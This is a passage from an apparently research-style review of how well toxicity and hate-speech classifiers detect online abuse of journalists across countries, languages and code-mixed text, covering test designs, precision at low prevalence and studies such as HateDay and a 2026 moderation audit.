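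Such accusations can make up much of the abuse. A study of posts about Rappler's chief executive, Maria Ressa, found that almost 60% of the attacks sought to undermine her professional credibility, according to the Centre for Freedom of the Media (2021). Typical terms were "LIAR", "Queen of Fake News" and "#Presstitute". An accusation of working for a foreign power, such as "Which embassy pays your salary?", may contain no rude words.

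A list of local insults would help with "presstitute" and "bayaran", which have few innocent uses. It would help much less with "yellow", since replies to a Philippine weather reporter may mention a yellow rainfall warning. For generic swear words, Rappler counted only posts that also named a journalist or news organisation. That rule doesn't help with replies, because they are all responses to a journalist already.

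Calling a reporter biased or a liar may be harassment or legitimate criticism, and labels do not always separate the two. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a model that rewrites toxic sentences in polite language. Its Hebrew test data grouped explicit insults with political disapproval and partisan hate speech. Models often removed harmless political criticism or left implied hostility in place. Perspective also performs poorly on political language in the United States. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of Congress in which no threshold gave it an F1 above 0.33 for detecting incivility.

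### Replies that mix languages

People who speak several languages often mix them in one reply or write one language in the script of another. Das, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *HateCheckHIn*, tested how this affects Perspective. They wrote sentence templates in Hindi and in mixtures of Hindi and English, and inserted the names of ten groups, including Muslims, Dalits and women. In December 2021, with a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged 69.7% of the hateful sentences in ordinary Hindi but only 30.4% of the mixed ones.

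| Form of the hateful sentence | Share caught |
|---|---|
| English, with the Hindi part in Hindi script | 66.0% |
| English, with the Hindi part in Latin script | 46.3% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 25.5% |
| English in Hindi script | 23.7% |
| Hindi in Hindi script, with a slur in Latin script | 19.4% |
| Hindi in Latin script, with a slur in Hindi script | 9.4% |

The change of script does not fully explain the last two results. Both concern slurs, and even in ordinary Hindi, Perspective caught only 31.8% of sentences with slurs, compared with 93.2% of direct threats.

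All 1,130 mixed sentences were hateful, so the test cannot measure a false positive rate for mixed language. The ordinary Hindi sentences included harmless ones, and Perspective wrongly flagged 70% of those that quoted hate speech to condemn it. A filter with the same weakness might hide replies from supporters who quote an attack on a journalist to object to it.

The test is also a poor guide to abuse of journalists because it counts abuse of a profession as not hateful. A classifier that flagged an attack on reporters as a group would score lower. That rule makes sense for hate speech but not for harassment of the press.

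Perspective now lists Hinglish among its languages, so its results may have improved since 2021. Mixed language still caused problems for the GemDetox model in 2025. In a manual check of 150 sentences in each of 15 languages, the model failed to detect toxicity most often in Hinglish, in about ten sentences (6.7%).

### Newer tests, and Perspective's last month

Nobody appears to have repeated the seven-country experiment with a later version of Perspective or with a large language model. Newer tests cover other places and words.

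Two papers cover Singlish, Singapore's variety of English. *LionGuard* (2024) introduces a classifier built for Singapore and compares it with others on a few example posts. Perspective missed a hateful post containing "CECA", the abbreviation of a trade agreement with India that some Singaporeans use as a slur for Indian immigrants. LionGuard caught it. But LionGuard missed a post that called someone "scum", which Perspective caught, so a local classifier can have gaps in ordinary English. In *Lost in Localization* (2025), Amazon's commercial moderation service had an F1 of 0.71 for hateful Singlish text but only 0.30 for insults. The low score for insults is a concern for journalists because much of the hostility they receive is unrelated to identity.

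A classifier can recognize a slur but still misjudge how someone is using it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested Perspective, four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three English slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and the systems had to distinguish hostile uses from reclaimed ones, in which members of the group use the word with pride or affection. No system's labels reliably matched the annotators', and all the systems did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Journalists and their supporters can also reclaim insults, for instance by calling themselves "proud presstitutes".

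Adding definitions of reclaimed and hostile use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. This suggests that a paragraph of instructions may not be enough to adapt a model to a new country. But the definitions probably gave the models little new information about these three slurs. Explaining that "lifafa" means a bribed journalist could help more, because a model may lack that information. The general models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are also well behind the leading models of late 2026.

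Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February and offers no help with moving to another service. Researchers who already have access could repeat the template test before the service closes on 31 December. The seven lists contain about 2,850 nouns and names, so testing each one in 33 sentences would take about 94,000 requests, or 26 hours at one request per second. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

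The possible replacements for Perspective also have limits. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers seven languages, while Perspective covers 18. OpenAI's moderation service uses a fixed set of categories, and the company can change the model behind it without changing its name. A newsroom could describe local insults in the written policy that Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept, but researchers would have to test whether the models apply the description correctly.

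### Abuse without a telltale word

Template tests examine one word at a time, so they cannot show whether a model detects irony, threats made of neutral words or replies that are abusive only in context. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that commercial moderation services miss implicit hate and new ways of describing a group, among other things.

Some attacks on journalists use almost no text. In *A Novel Methodology for Developing Automatic Harassment Classifiers for Twitter* (Arora, Guo and colleagues, 2020), women journalists described attackers who post a screenshot of a reporter's profile and encourage their followers to abuse her. Because the post does not contain her username as text, she gets no notification until the abuse arrives. Other attackers add her username to a hostile thread so that she will see it. That message may contain only her username, so a classifier would have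 to process the rest of the thread to recognise it as harassment.

The danger of a message can also depend on local law. *The Chilling* (2022), a 15-country study edited by Posetti and Shabbir (the paper by Wang and colleagues has the same title), reports that attackers in Pakistan accuse women journalists of blasphemy, which carries a maximum penalty of death. A reply that accuses a reporter of insulting the Prophet may contain no slur or threat. Journalists interviewed in Pakistan said that platforms rarely considered the cultural implications of abusive language and did not always act on reports of abuse in Urdu. Interviewees in Nigeria wanted platforms to adapt their detection algorithms to local conditions because the existing ones missed some situations that Nigerians find offensive.

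## Testing on people and countries absent from the training data

A newspaper in Nairobi that wants to filter replies to its reporters may have to use a classifier trained on replies to journalists elsewhere. Its editors need to know how well the classifier works on people, subjects and insults absent from the training data. The six-country study probably doesn't measure this, because its cross-validation seems to have put replies to each of the thirteen women in both the training and test data.

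### What a model can learn about one journalist

Pooled cross-validation splits each journalist's replies between the training and test sets, so the model trains on about 4,000 replies to each woman and then classifies about 1,000 more. Some of what it learns may apply only to her. If most of the Mandarin replies to one reporter are attacks, a model that uses the language of a reply, as ConvTreeTrans does, can learn to treat Mandarin as a sign of abuse. This would raise its score on the rest of her replies, but the same model might flag friendly Mandarin replies to a reporter in Taipei.

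Yin and Zubiaga concluded in their 2021 review that researchers had severely overestimated how well hate speech classifiers perform by testing them on posts from the same datasets used to train them. In one set of experiments, the language model BERT lost between 2 and 30 points of macro-F1 on other datasets. An earlier model lost about 30 points of F1. Its developers had extracted features from the training and test data together, so the features already contained information about the test posts.

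Newer models may lose less performance on new datasets, as the 2.6-point drop on misogyny in *From Specialization to Generalization* suggests. But a new dataset doesn't necessarily come from a new country, and neither result shows what happens when only the country changes.

### Three tests of increasing difficulty

Researchers can find out how much a classifier depends on familiar people and places by removing more and more of the related training data.

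| Test | Training data | What is new to the model |
|---|---|---|
| New replies | Other conversations with the same journalist, and replies to everyone else | The conversations |
| New journalist | Replies to her compatriots and to journalists elsewhere | The journalist |
| New country | Replies to journalists from other countries only | The journalist and her country |

In the new-country test, also called a leave-one-country-out test, researchers leave out each country in turn. *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech* (2026) describes a similar pair of tests for recordings in Finnish, French and Slovak. In one, the researchers pooled the languages but never put the same child in both the training and test data. In the other, they trained models on two languages and tested them on the third.

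The drops between the tests separate the effect of the person from that of the country:

person effect = score on new replies − score on a new journalist

country effect = score on a new journalist − score on a new country

The next table shows invented recall figures for two classifiers.

| | New replies | New journalist | New country | Person effect | Country effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80% | 70% | 68% | 10 points | 2 points |
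| Classifier B | 80% | 78% | 68% | 2 points | 10 points |

Both classifiers catch 68% of attacks in an unfamiliar country, but they miss the rest for different reasons. Classifier A relies on patterns specific to the journalists in its training data, so its developers should add more journalists, whose countries matter little. Classifier B works well on new journalists but less well in new countries, so it needs labelled replies from the new country.

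The subtraction works only if all three tests use the same replies, because one journalist's replies may be harder to classify than another's. The models also need equal amounts of training data. Leaving out one of the thirteen women removes about a thirteenth of the labels, while leaving out all five journalists listed under China removes more than a third. For a fair comparison, researchers could test on one of those five women twice, leaving out all five for the new-country test, then leaving out her and four women from other countries for the new-journalist test. Both models would then train on eight journalists and would differ mainly in whether those eight included the other four journalists listed under China.

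Newsrooms that give a large language model written instructions may do no training of their own, so researchers have less data to leave out when testing. They can still leave people and countries out of any labelled examples in the prompt and out of the replies that developers use to refine its wording. The model's original training data may also include public tweets from the test set. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing on replies posted after the model's training ended.

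### What the thirteen journalists' data would allow

Wang and colleagues could run some of these tests without labelling any more data. They could test on new replies for all thirteen women, although the woman with only 16 conversations would have about three in each part if the data were split into five parts.

Researchers can run the new-journalist test only for the ten women listed under China, India and the UK. Leaving out any of the other three also leaves out her country, so researchers can measure only the combined drop in performance from a new journalist and a new country.

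An estimate of the average country effect would therefore be based on only three countries. If the effects in those countries had a standard deviation of 3 points, their average would have to exceed about 7.5 points for a *t*-test to distinguish it from zero, so the test could detect a large loss in performance but not a moderate one.

The results for China would also be hard to interpret. If the Australian Strategic Policy Institute is right that one network was behind much of the abuse of Asian women journalists, the same accounts may have attacked several of the five. Replies in the dataset call journalists an "American dog" and a "banana", a slur for people of Asian descent whom the speaker considers too Western. A text-based classifier trained on such replies to four of the women would probably detect the same insults in replies to the fifth. If recall fell after researchers left out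 all five, the reason might be that the training data lacked examples from this campaign rather than from the country.

### From footballers to politicians

*DoDo Learning* (Williams, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, is the closest experiment on public figures. It tested whether classifiers trained on abuse of one group worked for another. It covers one country and no journalists, so it provides no estimate of a country effect, but it shows how much a change of occupation or gender can matter when the country and language stay the same.

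The researchers collected 28,000 English tweets, 7,000 each mentioning male UK MPs, female UK MPs, and male and female players in England's top football divisions. Annotators labelled each tweet as positive, neutral, critical or abusive. The researchers trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, on two groups at a time and measured its macro-F1 over the four classes.

| Training data | Tested on the same groups | Tested on the other groups |
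|---|---|---|
| Footballers | 0.654 | 0.576 (MPs) |
| MPs | 0.682 | 0.560 (footballers) |
| Men | 0.718 | 0.724 (women) |
| Women | 0.722 | 0.690 (men) |

The two scores in each row come from different tweets, so part of the gap may reflect how difficult the tweets are. Comparing models on the same tweets avoids this problem. On tweets to MPs, the model trained on footballers scored 10.6 points lower than the one trained on MPs. On tweets to footballers, the model trained on MPs scored 9.4 points lower than the one trained on footballers. Gender mattered much less. On tweets to women, the model trained on men scored no lower than the one trained on women, and on tweets to men, the model trained on women scored 2.8 points lower than the one trained on men. The training data for each gender covered both sport and politics, which probably helped.

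The subject of the tweets may not explain all of the drop in performance between occupations. Only 1% to 3% of the test tweets to footballers were abusive and most were positive, while 12% to 13% of those to MPs were abusive and about half were critical. Crowdworkers also labelled the tweets to footballers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, while a small trained team labelled those to MPs, with a kappa of 0.67. Some of the apparent errors may come from the two groups applying the same definitions differently.

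Even so, a loss of about ten points within one country is a reason for caution when comparing countries. Replies to a British football reporter and a British political reporter may differ more, in the features a classifier uses, than replies to two political reporters in London and Delhi. If journalists from the left-out country also cover different subjects, a leave-one-country-out test will count the effect of subject as an effect of country.

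Variety in the training data helped more than volume. A model trained on 3,000 tweets divided equally among the four groups had a macro-F1 of 0.701 on the whole test set. Models trained on 3,000 tweets from a single group scored between 0.612 and 0.676. A model trained on all 12,000 tweets scored only 0.731. A project that can pay for a fixed number of labels should probably spread them over many kinds of journalist.

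Williams and colleagues also left one group at a time out of the training data. Leaving out female MPs lowered macro-F1 by 2.9 points, while leaving out any other group lowered it by less than one point. These scores cover all four groups, including the three used in training, so they understate any loss for the group left out. Other researchers cannot easily calculate that loss because privacy rules prevent the institute from releasing the tweets.

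### Adapting a classifier with a few local examples

If a classifier does badly in a new country, its developers may be able to improve it without training a new one from scratch. Williams and colleagues took models trained on one group and continued training them on 50 to 3,000 tweets from another. In almost all cases, performance on the new group improved notably after 125 tweets. It mostly levelled off by 500, except when the researchers adapted a model from male footballers to male MPs. The models generally performed as well on the original group as they had before, and some performed better.

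A newsroom might need to read many more than 125 replies to get the same benefit. The researchers had added tweets that were likely to be abusive to their training data, so 125 tweets contained about 20 to 42 abusive ones, depending on the group. A random sample of 125 tweets to female footballers would contain one or two. Searching for known insults is quicker but can miss the local insults that are most important for the classifier to learn.

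Checking the adapted classifier takes more labels than adapting it. To estimate a recall of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 80 abusive replies that they have not used for training. If 12.6% of replies are attacks, as in the six-country data, they would have to label about 640 randomly chosen replies to find that many, and more if the replies come from only a few conversations.

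Developers can get a rough idea of how well a model will transfer before anyone labels the new data. One measure is the Jaccard similarity of two vocabularies *A* and *B*:

*J* = number of words in both *A* and *B* ÷ number of words in *A* or *B*

Across the pairs of groups in DoDo, this measure correlated at 0.7 with macro-F1 on the new group. The data came from only four groups, so the relationship may not hold elsewhere. The measure is also poor at detecting slurs missing from the training data. English replies in Britain and Pakistan could share most of their vocabulary and score as similar even if the few words that differ include the local insults for journalists.

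### Separating language from subject

If a classifier trained on English comments about Wikipedia articles does badly on Turkish tweets about politics, the cause could be the new language, the new subject or both. Glavaš, Karan and Vulić (2020), in *XHATE-999*, separated the two effects by having people translate the same 999 English test items into Albanian, Croatian, German, Russian and Turkish. They told the translators to preserve the level of abuse, even if this meant inventing an equivalent insult.

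The items came from three datasets: personal attacks on Wikipedia, aggression on Facebook and Twitter, and hateful comments on Fox News stories. The researchers first measured what happened when the dataset changed but the language stayed English. The table gives the F1 scores of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, as percentages.

| Training data | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on Facebook and Twitter | Tested on Fox News |
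|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 87.8 | 50.4 | 44.1 |
| Facebook and Twitter | 82.6 | 77.2 | 62.6 |
| Fox News | 54.8 | 57.1 | 70.3 |

A classifier trained on Wikipedia scored 26.8 points lower on the Facebook and Twitter posts than one trained on similar posts, although the Wikipedia training set was about seven times as large. A classifier could therefore perform much worse for an English-speaking newsroom even if its training data was also in English. The subject, the platform and the definition of abuse all changed together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

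The researchers then trained multilingual models on English and tested them on the translations. On the Wikipedia comments, performance fell least in German and most in Turkish. On the Facebook and Twitter posts, performance was much more stable across languages. When a model classified an English item correctly but its translation incorrectly, it had missed abuse in 90% of cases. Typical examples were deliberately misspelled insults and idioms such as "bird brain". If newer models have the same weakness, journalists who receive replies in a language without labelled data are more likely to see unfiltered abuse than to lose harmless replies.

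Glavaš and colleagues reduced the loss by using unlabelled text. They took up to 200,000 sentences in each target language that contained words such as "stupid" and trained one model to predict hidden parts of them. This raised F1 by 16.5 points on the Turkish versions of the Wikipedia comments. The method could suit countries that have plenty of public text but no labelled replies to journalists.

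XHATE-999 doesn't test for differences between countries, however, because the researchers replaced any item that depended on local knowledge. They would have replaced an accusation that makes sense only in Pakistan. To separate the effect of country from that of language for journalists, researchers could compare English replies to reporters in Pakistan and in the UK, then English and Urdu replies to the same Pakistani reporters. In the second comparison, though, people who reply in English may differ from those who reply in Urdu.

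*When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) trains a classifier on each of 14 languages and tests it on all the others. It also compares training on all the available data with training on a set that represents every language equally. This design can show which languages' training data improves detection in other languages, but it does not compare countries that share a language.

### When datasets define abuse differently

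A classifier can also score lower on a new dataset because that dataset's annotators were asked a different question. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, trained BERT on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments labeled "toxic" or "normal". They tested it on tweets from two other datasets, whose annotators had used more specific labels. They trained a second version without the harmless comments about Wikipedia's own affairs, such as editing and copyright.

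| Label of the tweets | Number of tweets | Share caught, all training comments | Share caught, without harmless comments about Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 27,150 | 94% | 96% |
| Hateful | 4,965 | 62% | 67% |
| Racist | 1,976 | 35% | 40% |
| Sexist | 3,430 | 26% | 30% |

The first version's macro-F1 of 0.90 overstates how well the classifier transferred. The score was high because nearly three-quarters of the offensive tweets had the broad label "abusive", which resembles "toxic". The classifier missed about three-quarters of the sexist tweets, a serious weakness in a filter for women journalists.

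This is partly because the labels mean different things. Wikipedia's annotators looked for comments rude enough to make someone leave a discussion. The annotators of the sexist tweets also counted tweets that defended sexism, which people can do politely. A classifier that doesn't flag a polite defense of sexism may be applying the Wikipedia definition correctly. A leave-one-country-out test therefore also needs the same labeling rules for every country, or differences between the labels will be counted as an effect of country.

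The second version caught more of every kind of abuse and correctly classified 97% of harmless tweets, up from 96%. The comments about Wikipedia were apparently too narrow a sample of harmless text for training the first version. Training on replies to only a few journalists could cause the same problem. If most of the harmless replies in a training set concern American elections, a classifier might flag ordinary talk about Lebanese banking as abusive.

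The balance of abusive and harmless comments in the training data also affects results. As Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko added more harmless comments, the classifier caught fewer hateful, racist and sexist tweets, but macro-F1 barely changed. Leaving out a country with unusually heavy abuse would change that balance, so researchers should keep it constant across the three tests.

### A new country in the same language

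*Overview of HOMO-LAT at IberLEF 2025* (2025) describes a competition that came closer to isolating the effect of country, using Reddit posts from 19 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Competitors trained their systems on posts from Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. One track tested the systems on posts from the same four countries, and the other on posts from countries absent from the training data, such as Bolivia and Cuba. The systems had to decide whether a post was positive, neutral or negative towards an LGBTQ+ term it contained. This differs from detecting abuse of an individual, since a post can be negative about a group without attacking anyone in particular.

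In *PLD at HOMO-LAT 2025*, Olivert-Iserte, Caballero-García-Alcaide and Guijarro-Martínez (2025) tried to remove regional differences before classification by translating every post into English with GPT-4o-mini. This also let them use models trained mainly on English. For each new post, they retrieved the most similar labelled posts from each class as context. Translation might help with unfamiliar grammar or spelling, but it could lose the meaning of a local insult. A literal translation of "lifafa", for example, would turn an accusation of bribery into a remark about an envelope.

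The difference between a system's scores on the two tracks would not isolate the country effect either, because the tracks use different posts. To isolate it, the organisers would need to train a second version of each system, replacing some posts from the original four countries with an equal number from Bolivia, and test both versions on the remaining Bolivian posts.

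## Testing on random samples of each country's posts

Most of the tests described so far used posts that researchers had selected or written, because random posts contain very little abuse. Classifiers usually score better on these posts than on random ones. For India, Kenya, Nigeria and the US, researchers have also tested classifiers on random samples of tweets. The scores are much lower and hard to compare between countries, because hate speech is several times more common in the Indian sample than in the others.

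### Why selected posts flatter a classifier

A selected test set usually contains a much higher share of abuse than real life. *When Does Hate Transfer?*, the study of 14 languages, builds a dataset for each language from about 4,500 hateful posts and an equal number of other posts. This keeps the amount of data constant across languages, but precision on a balanced set is a poor guide to precision in real use. The hypothetical classifier from the first section had a precision of 4% at a prevalence of 0.29%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision on a balanced set would be 94%.

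Language models show the same effect. In one group of results in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), precision was 28% to 47% when harmful sentences were in the minority, and 76% to 88% when harmful and harmless sentences were equally common.

Selected posts may also be clearer than typical ones and cover different subjects. Political hatred, for example, is common on Twitter but rare in most academic datasets.

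### HateDay

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries from all public tweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022, excluding retweets. Three annotators per country labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and majority vote set the final label. All the annotators were citizens of the country concerned, except for one German living in the US. They followed a detailed rulebook and practised on other posts until their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) reached 0.7.

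HateDay counted a tweet as hateful only if it attacked someone because of a characteristic such as religion, gender or political affiliation. It labelled "Stop spewing rubbish, fool", from the Nigerian sample, as offensive rather than hateful. HateDay therefore tests how well classifiers detect hate speech, not harassment.

The researchers tested open-source classifiers, two small language models, and Perspective's score for attacks on identity. The scores in the table are average precision.

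| Country | Best model on random tweets | Academic datasets | Random tweets (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Perspective | 61.9% | 42.9% (±5.8) |
| Nigeria | Locally trained model | 65.7% | 30.9% (±1.3) |
| US | Perspective | 58.9% | 12.3% (±3.4) |
| Kenya | Perspective | 31.6% | 9.1% (±6.1) |

The paper gives a second figure, 52.9%, for Perspective on the American academic datasets and doesn't explain the difference. With either figure, the best model's score fell in every country. Averaged across all languages, countries and models, precision was 87.2% on template sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets.

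These drops overstate how much worse the models became at telling hateful posts from others, because any model's average precision tends to be higher on a dataset with a larger share of hateful posts.

### Comparing the countries with chance

The same problem affects comparisons between countries. The next table uses only Perspective, so the model is the same for every country. It divides each score by the prevalence, which is roughly what a random ranking would score.

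| Country | Prevalence of hate | Average precision | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% | 25 |
| US | 0.5% | 12.3% | 25 |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 8.6% | 29 |
| Kenya | 0.155% | 9.1% | 59 |

Kenya moves from near the bottom to the top, although its multiple is sensitive to rounding. The paper gives a prevalence of 0.2%, which would make the multiple 46, but it also reports 31 hateful tweets out of 20,000, or 0.155%, which would make it higher. Nigeria's prevalence is rounded to 0.3%, so its multiple could be from 25 to 34. For India, the paper states a prevalence of 1.7% but reports 430 hateful tweets, which is 2.15% of the sample and would lower the multiple to 20.

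Dividing by the prevalence doesn't make the comparison fair either. Suppose that a classifier catches 50% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1% of all others in every country. The formula for precision then gives these results:

| Country | Precision | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
| India | 46% | 27 |
| US | 20% | 40 |
| Nigeria | 13% | 44 |
| Kenya | 7% | 46 |

This classifier behaves identically in all four countries, but its precision is six times as high in India as in Kenya. When precision is expressed as a multiple of chance, Kenya ranks first. The maximum possible multiple is higher in countries where hate is rarer. A perfect ranking would score 59 times chance in India and 645 times chance in Kenya.

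Perspective's actual scores follow a similar pattern. The resemblance is only rough, because precision at one threshold is a different measure from average precision. Still, HateDay provides little evidence that Perspective detects hate less well in Kenya than in India.

It is better to compare the share of hateful tweets a model catches when it flags the same share of all tweets in each country. Because nearly all tweets are harmless, the share flagged is close to the false positive rate, and the prevalence of hate hardly affects the comparison. Tonneau and colleagues found that flagging the top-scoring 10% of tweets would catch between 70% and 90% of the hateful ones in most of the 12 samples. The exception was the Turkish sample, at 40%. These figures are imprecise for samples with few hateful tweets. Kenya's has only 31, so an estimate of 80% there would have a 95% confidence interval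 of about 14 points either way.

### The locally trained Nigerian model

The Nigerian model and Perspective ranked the same tweets but scored 30.9% and 8.6%, so differences in prevalence cannot explain the gap. This suggests that local training can help a lot. But the HateDay rulebook took some of its definitions from the project that trained the Nigerian model, so part of the advantage may come from a shared idea of what counts as hate. The Nigerian model's reported interval of ±1.3 points also looks too narrow, because India's was more than four times as wide even though its sample contained several times as many hateful tweets.

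In India, five classifiers trained on abusive posts in Indian languages and Indian English all performed worse than Perspective. The best had an average precision of 7.8%, compared with Perspective's 42.9%.

The subjects covered by the training data may matter more than the amount of data. Across the 12 samples, average precision was higher where academic datasets covered the same targets as real hate speech (a correlation of 0.76), but it had no significant correlation with the number of labelled posts. In India, 41% of the hate concerned religion, which Indian datasets cover well, while in the US much of it concerned politics, which American datasets largely neglect. However, India also had the highest share of hateful posts, which raises average precision by itself, so the correlation may partly reflect prevalence.

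### The larger audit of 2026

The 2026 audit of Twitter's moderation, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, used tweets from the same day. Tonneau and colleagues increased each random sample to 30,000 tweets. For each language or country, they added 15,000 tweets chosen in proportion to early likes, replies and shares, bringing the total to 540,000. The labels followed Twitter's own policy, which does not list political groups as protected, according to the researchers.

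| Country | Hateful tweets among 30,000 | Best average precision | Multiple of chance | Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 167 | 28% | 50 | 0.63 |
| Kenya | 59 | 10% | 51 | 0.51 |
| US | 52 | 7% | 40 | 0.64 |
| Nigeria | 51 | 5% | 29 | 0.53 |

Nigeria fell from second place to last. Perspective was now the best model there, so the local model's average precision was at most about 5%, down from 31%. The tweets came from the same day, so the change in labels is the most likely reason, although an error in the earlier figure is also possible. In the US, a small classifier trained on English hate speech replaced Perspective as the best model. A ranking of countries or models can therefore change with the definition of hate, even if the models stay the same.

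The three lower scores are easier to compare than those in HateDay because Kenya, the US and Nigeria have almost the same prevalence of hate here. Their scores differ by up to 5 points, which could easily be due to chance, since the intervals for Perspective in these countries in HateDay were between 3.4 and 6.5 points either way. India's prevalence and score are both about three times Kenya's. Neither the differences among the three countries nor India's higher score is good evidence that the classifiers work better in one country than in another, but with 50 or 60 hateful tweets in a sample, a substantial gap could also go undetected.

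Annotators agreed less in Kenya and Nigeria than in India and the US, which may lower the scores for Kenya and Nigeria. The study's first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. This makes the labels more consistent across countries, but it gives one person's reading of the policy priority over local judgement.

Unlike the language samples, the country samples also depend on the location in users' profiles, from which the researchers could infer a country for only about 25% of users. People can leave the field empty or enter a joke or a false location, and accounts set up to harass someone may be especially likely to do so. Tonneau and colleagues describe the country samples as less representative and use them only as a secondary check.

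### Ranking tweets for human review

No threshold worked well in the audit, but the classifiers' ranking can still save moderators time, because about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. At the average prevalence of 0.29%, a random sample of 30,000 tweets contains about 87 hateful ones. A moderator who read the 960 highest-scoring tweets would find about 44 of them, or one in every 22 tweets read, compared with about three in 960 tweets chosen at random.

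Automatically removing all 960 tweets would delete more than 900 that were not hateful. A person can make the final decision instead, and the ranking spares that person most of the reading.

The researchers simulated this process with three moderators checking each tweet. They ranked tweets by both hate score and early engagement, since a tweet that nobody sees does less harm. With the staff that Twitter reported in 2023, moderation would have prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hate, on average across six languages. A large reduction in this engagement required about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic, partly because the classifiers ranked Arabic tweets less well. A platform that assigns the same number of moderators to each language would therefore protect some users much better than others.

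Ranking tweets by engagement works better for a platform than for a journalist. About two-thirds of hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares after ten minutes, so this method ranks them last. But a journalist may see a hostile reply in her notifications even if nobody else reads it, so a filter for her feed should rank replies by how abusive they are.

### Language models since GPT-5.1

The two small language models in HateDay did worse than Perspective in all four countries. Llama 3.1, for instance, had an average precision of 13.4% in India and 1.5% in Kenya. The researchers asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. This put the models at a disadvantage because thousands of tweets can tie when there are only four possible scores.

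The 2026 audit tested GPT-5.1 with a definition of hate speech but no labelled examples. The model had very low precision. It also returned a single label for each tweet, so a newsroom using it this way could not rank the flagged tweets for review.

OpenAI has since released newer models, but nobody appears to have tested any of them on a random sample from each of several countries. Recent tests use selected posts. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on template sentences in September 2026. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless sentences not flagged, was between 95% and 97%.

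Even a model with such high scores may have low precision when hate is rare. With a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 4%, its precision would be only 6.5% at a prevalence of 0.29%. Its real precision could be higher, because the harmless template sentences are deliberately harder to classify than most harmless tweets.

The template test also found a weakness that matters for women journalists. Wang and Song used 325 hateful templates and changed only the group named in each. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points. In their explanations, the models often classed a sentence such as "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of an individual. Giving them a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap.

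In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two systems that read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. One of their five test sets contains real posts from the social network Bluesky, of which 1,105 out of 3,689 (30%) are unsafe. Another pairs each comment that breaks a rule with one that does not. Because of these proportions, neither set can show how many false alarms a moderator would face in an ordinary feed.

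### The United States and New Zealand

A random sample without labels provides much less information. For *Stronger Together*, Wong (2025) collected 10,000 English tweets a month from each of the US and New Zealand, from June 2018 to May 2023. Wong trained a classifier on an older dataset of about 25,000 tweets labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, and applied it to both countries' tweets.

The classifier found no hate speech in either country. On test tweets from the older dataset, it had an accuracy of 89% but a macro-F1 of only 0.59. One would expect these scores from a model that almost never labels a tweet hateful. If its F1 for hate were zero, the other two classes would need to average 0.885 to produce that macro-F1. Only 5.8% of the training tweets were hateful, so the model could misclassify all of them and still be accurate overall. A comparison of flag rates would show no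 difference between the two countries, although the classifier was useless for detecting hate in both.

Wong then gave the underlying language model 50,000 unlabelled tweets from New Zealand before training it on the same labelled dataset. Macro-F1 rose to 0.77, and the new classifier flagged about 500 to 600 tweets a year as hateful in a separate New Zealand sample. The labelled test tweets still came from the older dataset, and nobody checked the flagged tweets from New Zealand, so the second model may have learned the rare class better without adapting to New Zealand tweets.

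### From random tweets to replies

Replies make up 57% of the tweets in both the Indian and US samples, 68% in the Kenyan sample and 72% in the Nigerian one. But these include replies to anyone, not just journalists, and the researchers recorded the writer's country, not the recipient's. A classifier that works well on tweets from Kenya may not work well on replies to a Kenyan journalist, because some of the journalist's attackers may live elsewhere.

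High precision is easier to achieve when abuse is more common. The best classifiers found half of the hateful tweets at a false positive rate of about 3%. If a classifier separated abuse from harmless replies equally well, and 12.6% of 10,000 replies were attacks, as in the six-country study, a moderator would have to read about 900 replies to find half of the attacks. About 70% of those 900 would be attacks, compared with one in 22 among random tweets. An average precision like India's 42.9% would also be less impressive here, because it would be only 3.4 times chance.

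The false positive rate could be higher on replies to journalists, because they contain more arguments and more anger at third parties than random tweets do. But some errors in the hate speech tests would be correct decisions in a harassment filter. In HateDay, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful, and many such insults would count as abuse if aimed at a journalist.

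A more serious problem is that annotators and classifiers both worked from the text of each tweet alone, without context. Tonneau and colleagues found that many high-scoring "neutral" tweets were replies that might have been hateful, such as "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", but were impossible to judge without the conversation. A test for journalists should show annotators the post being replied to and the thread, and compare how classifiers perform with and without that context.

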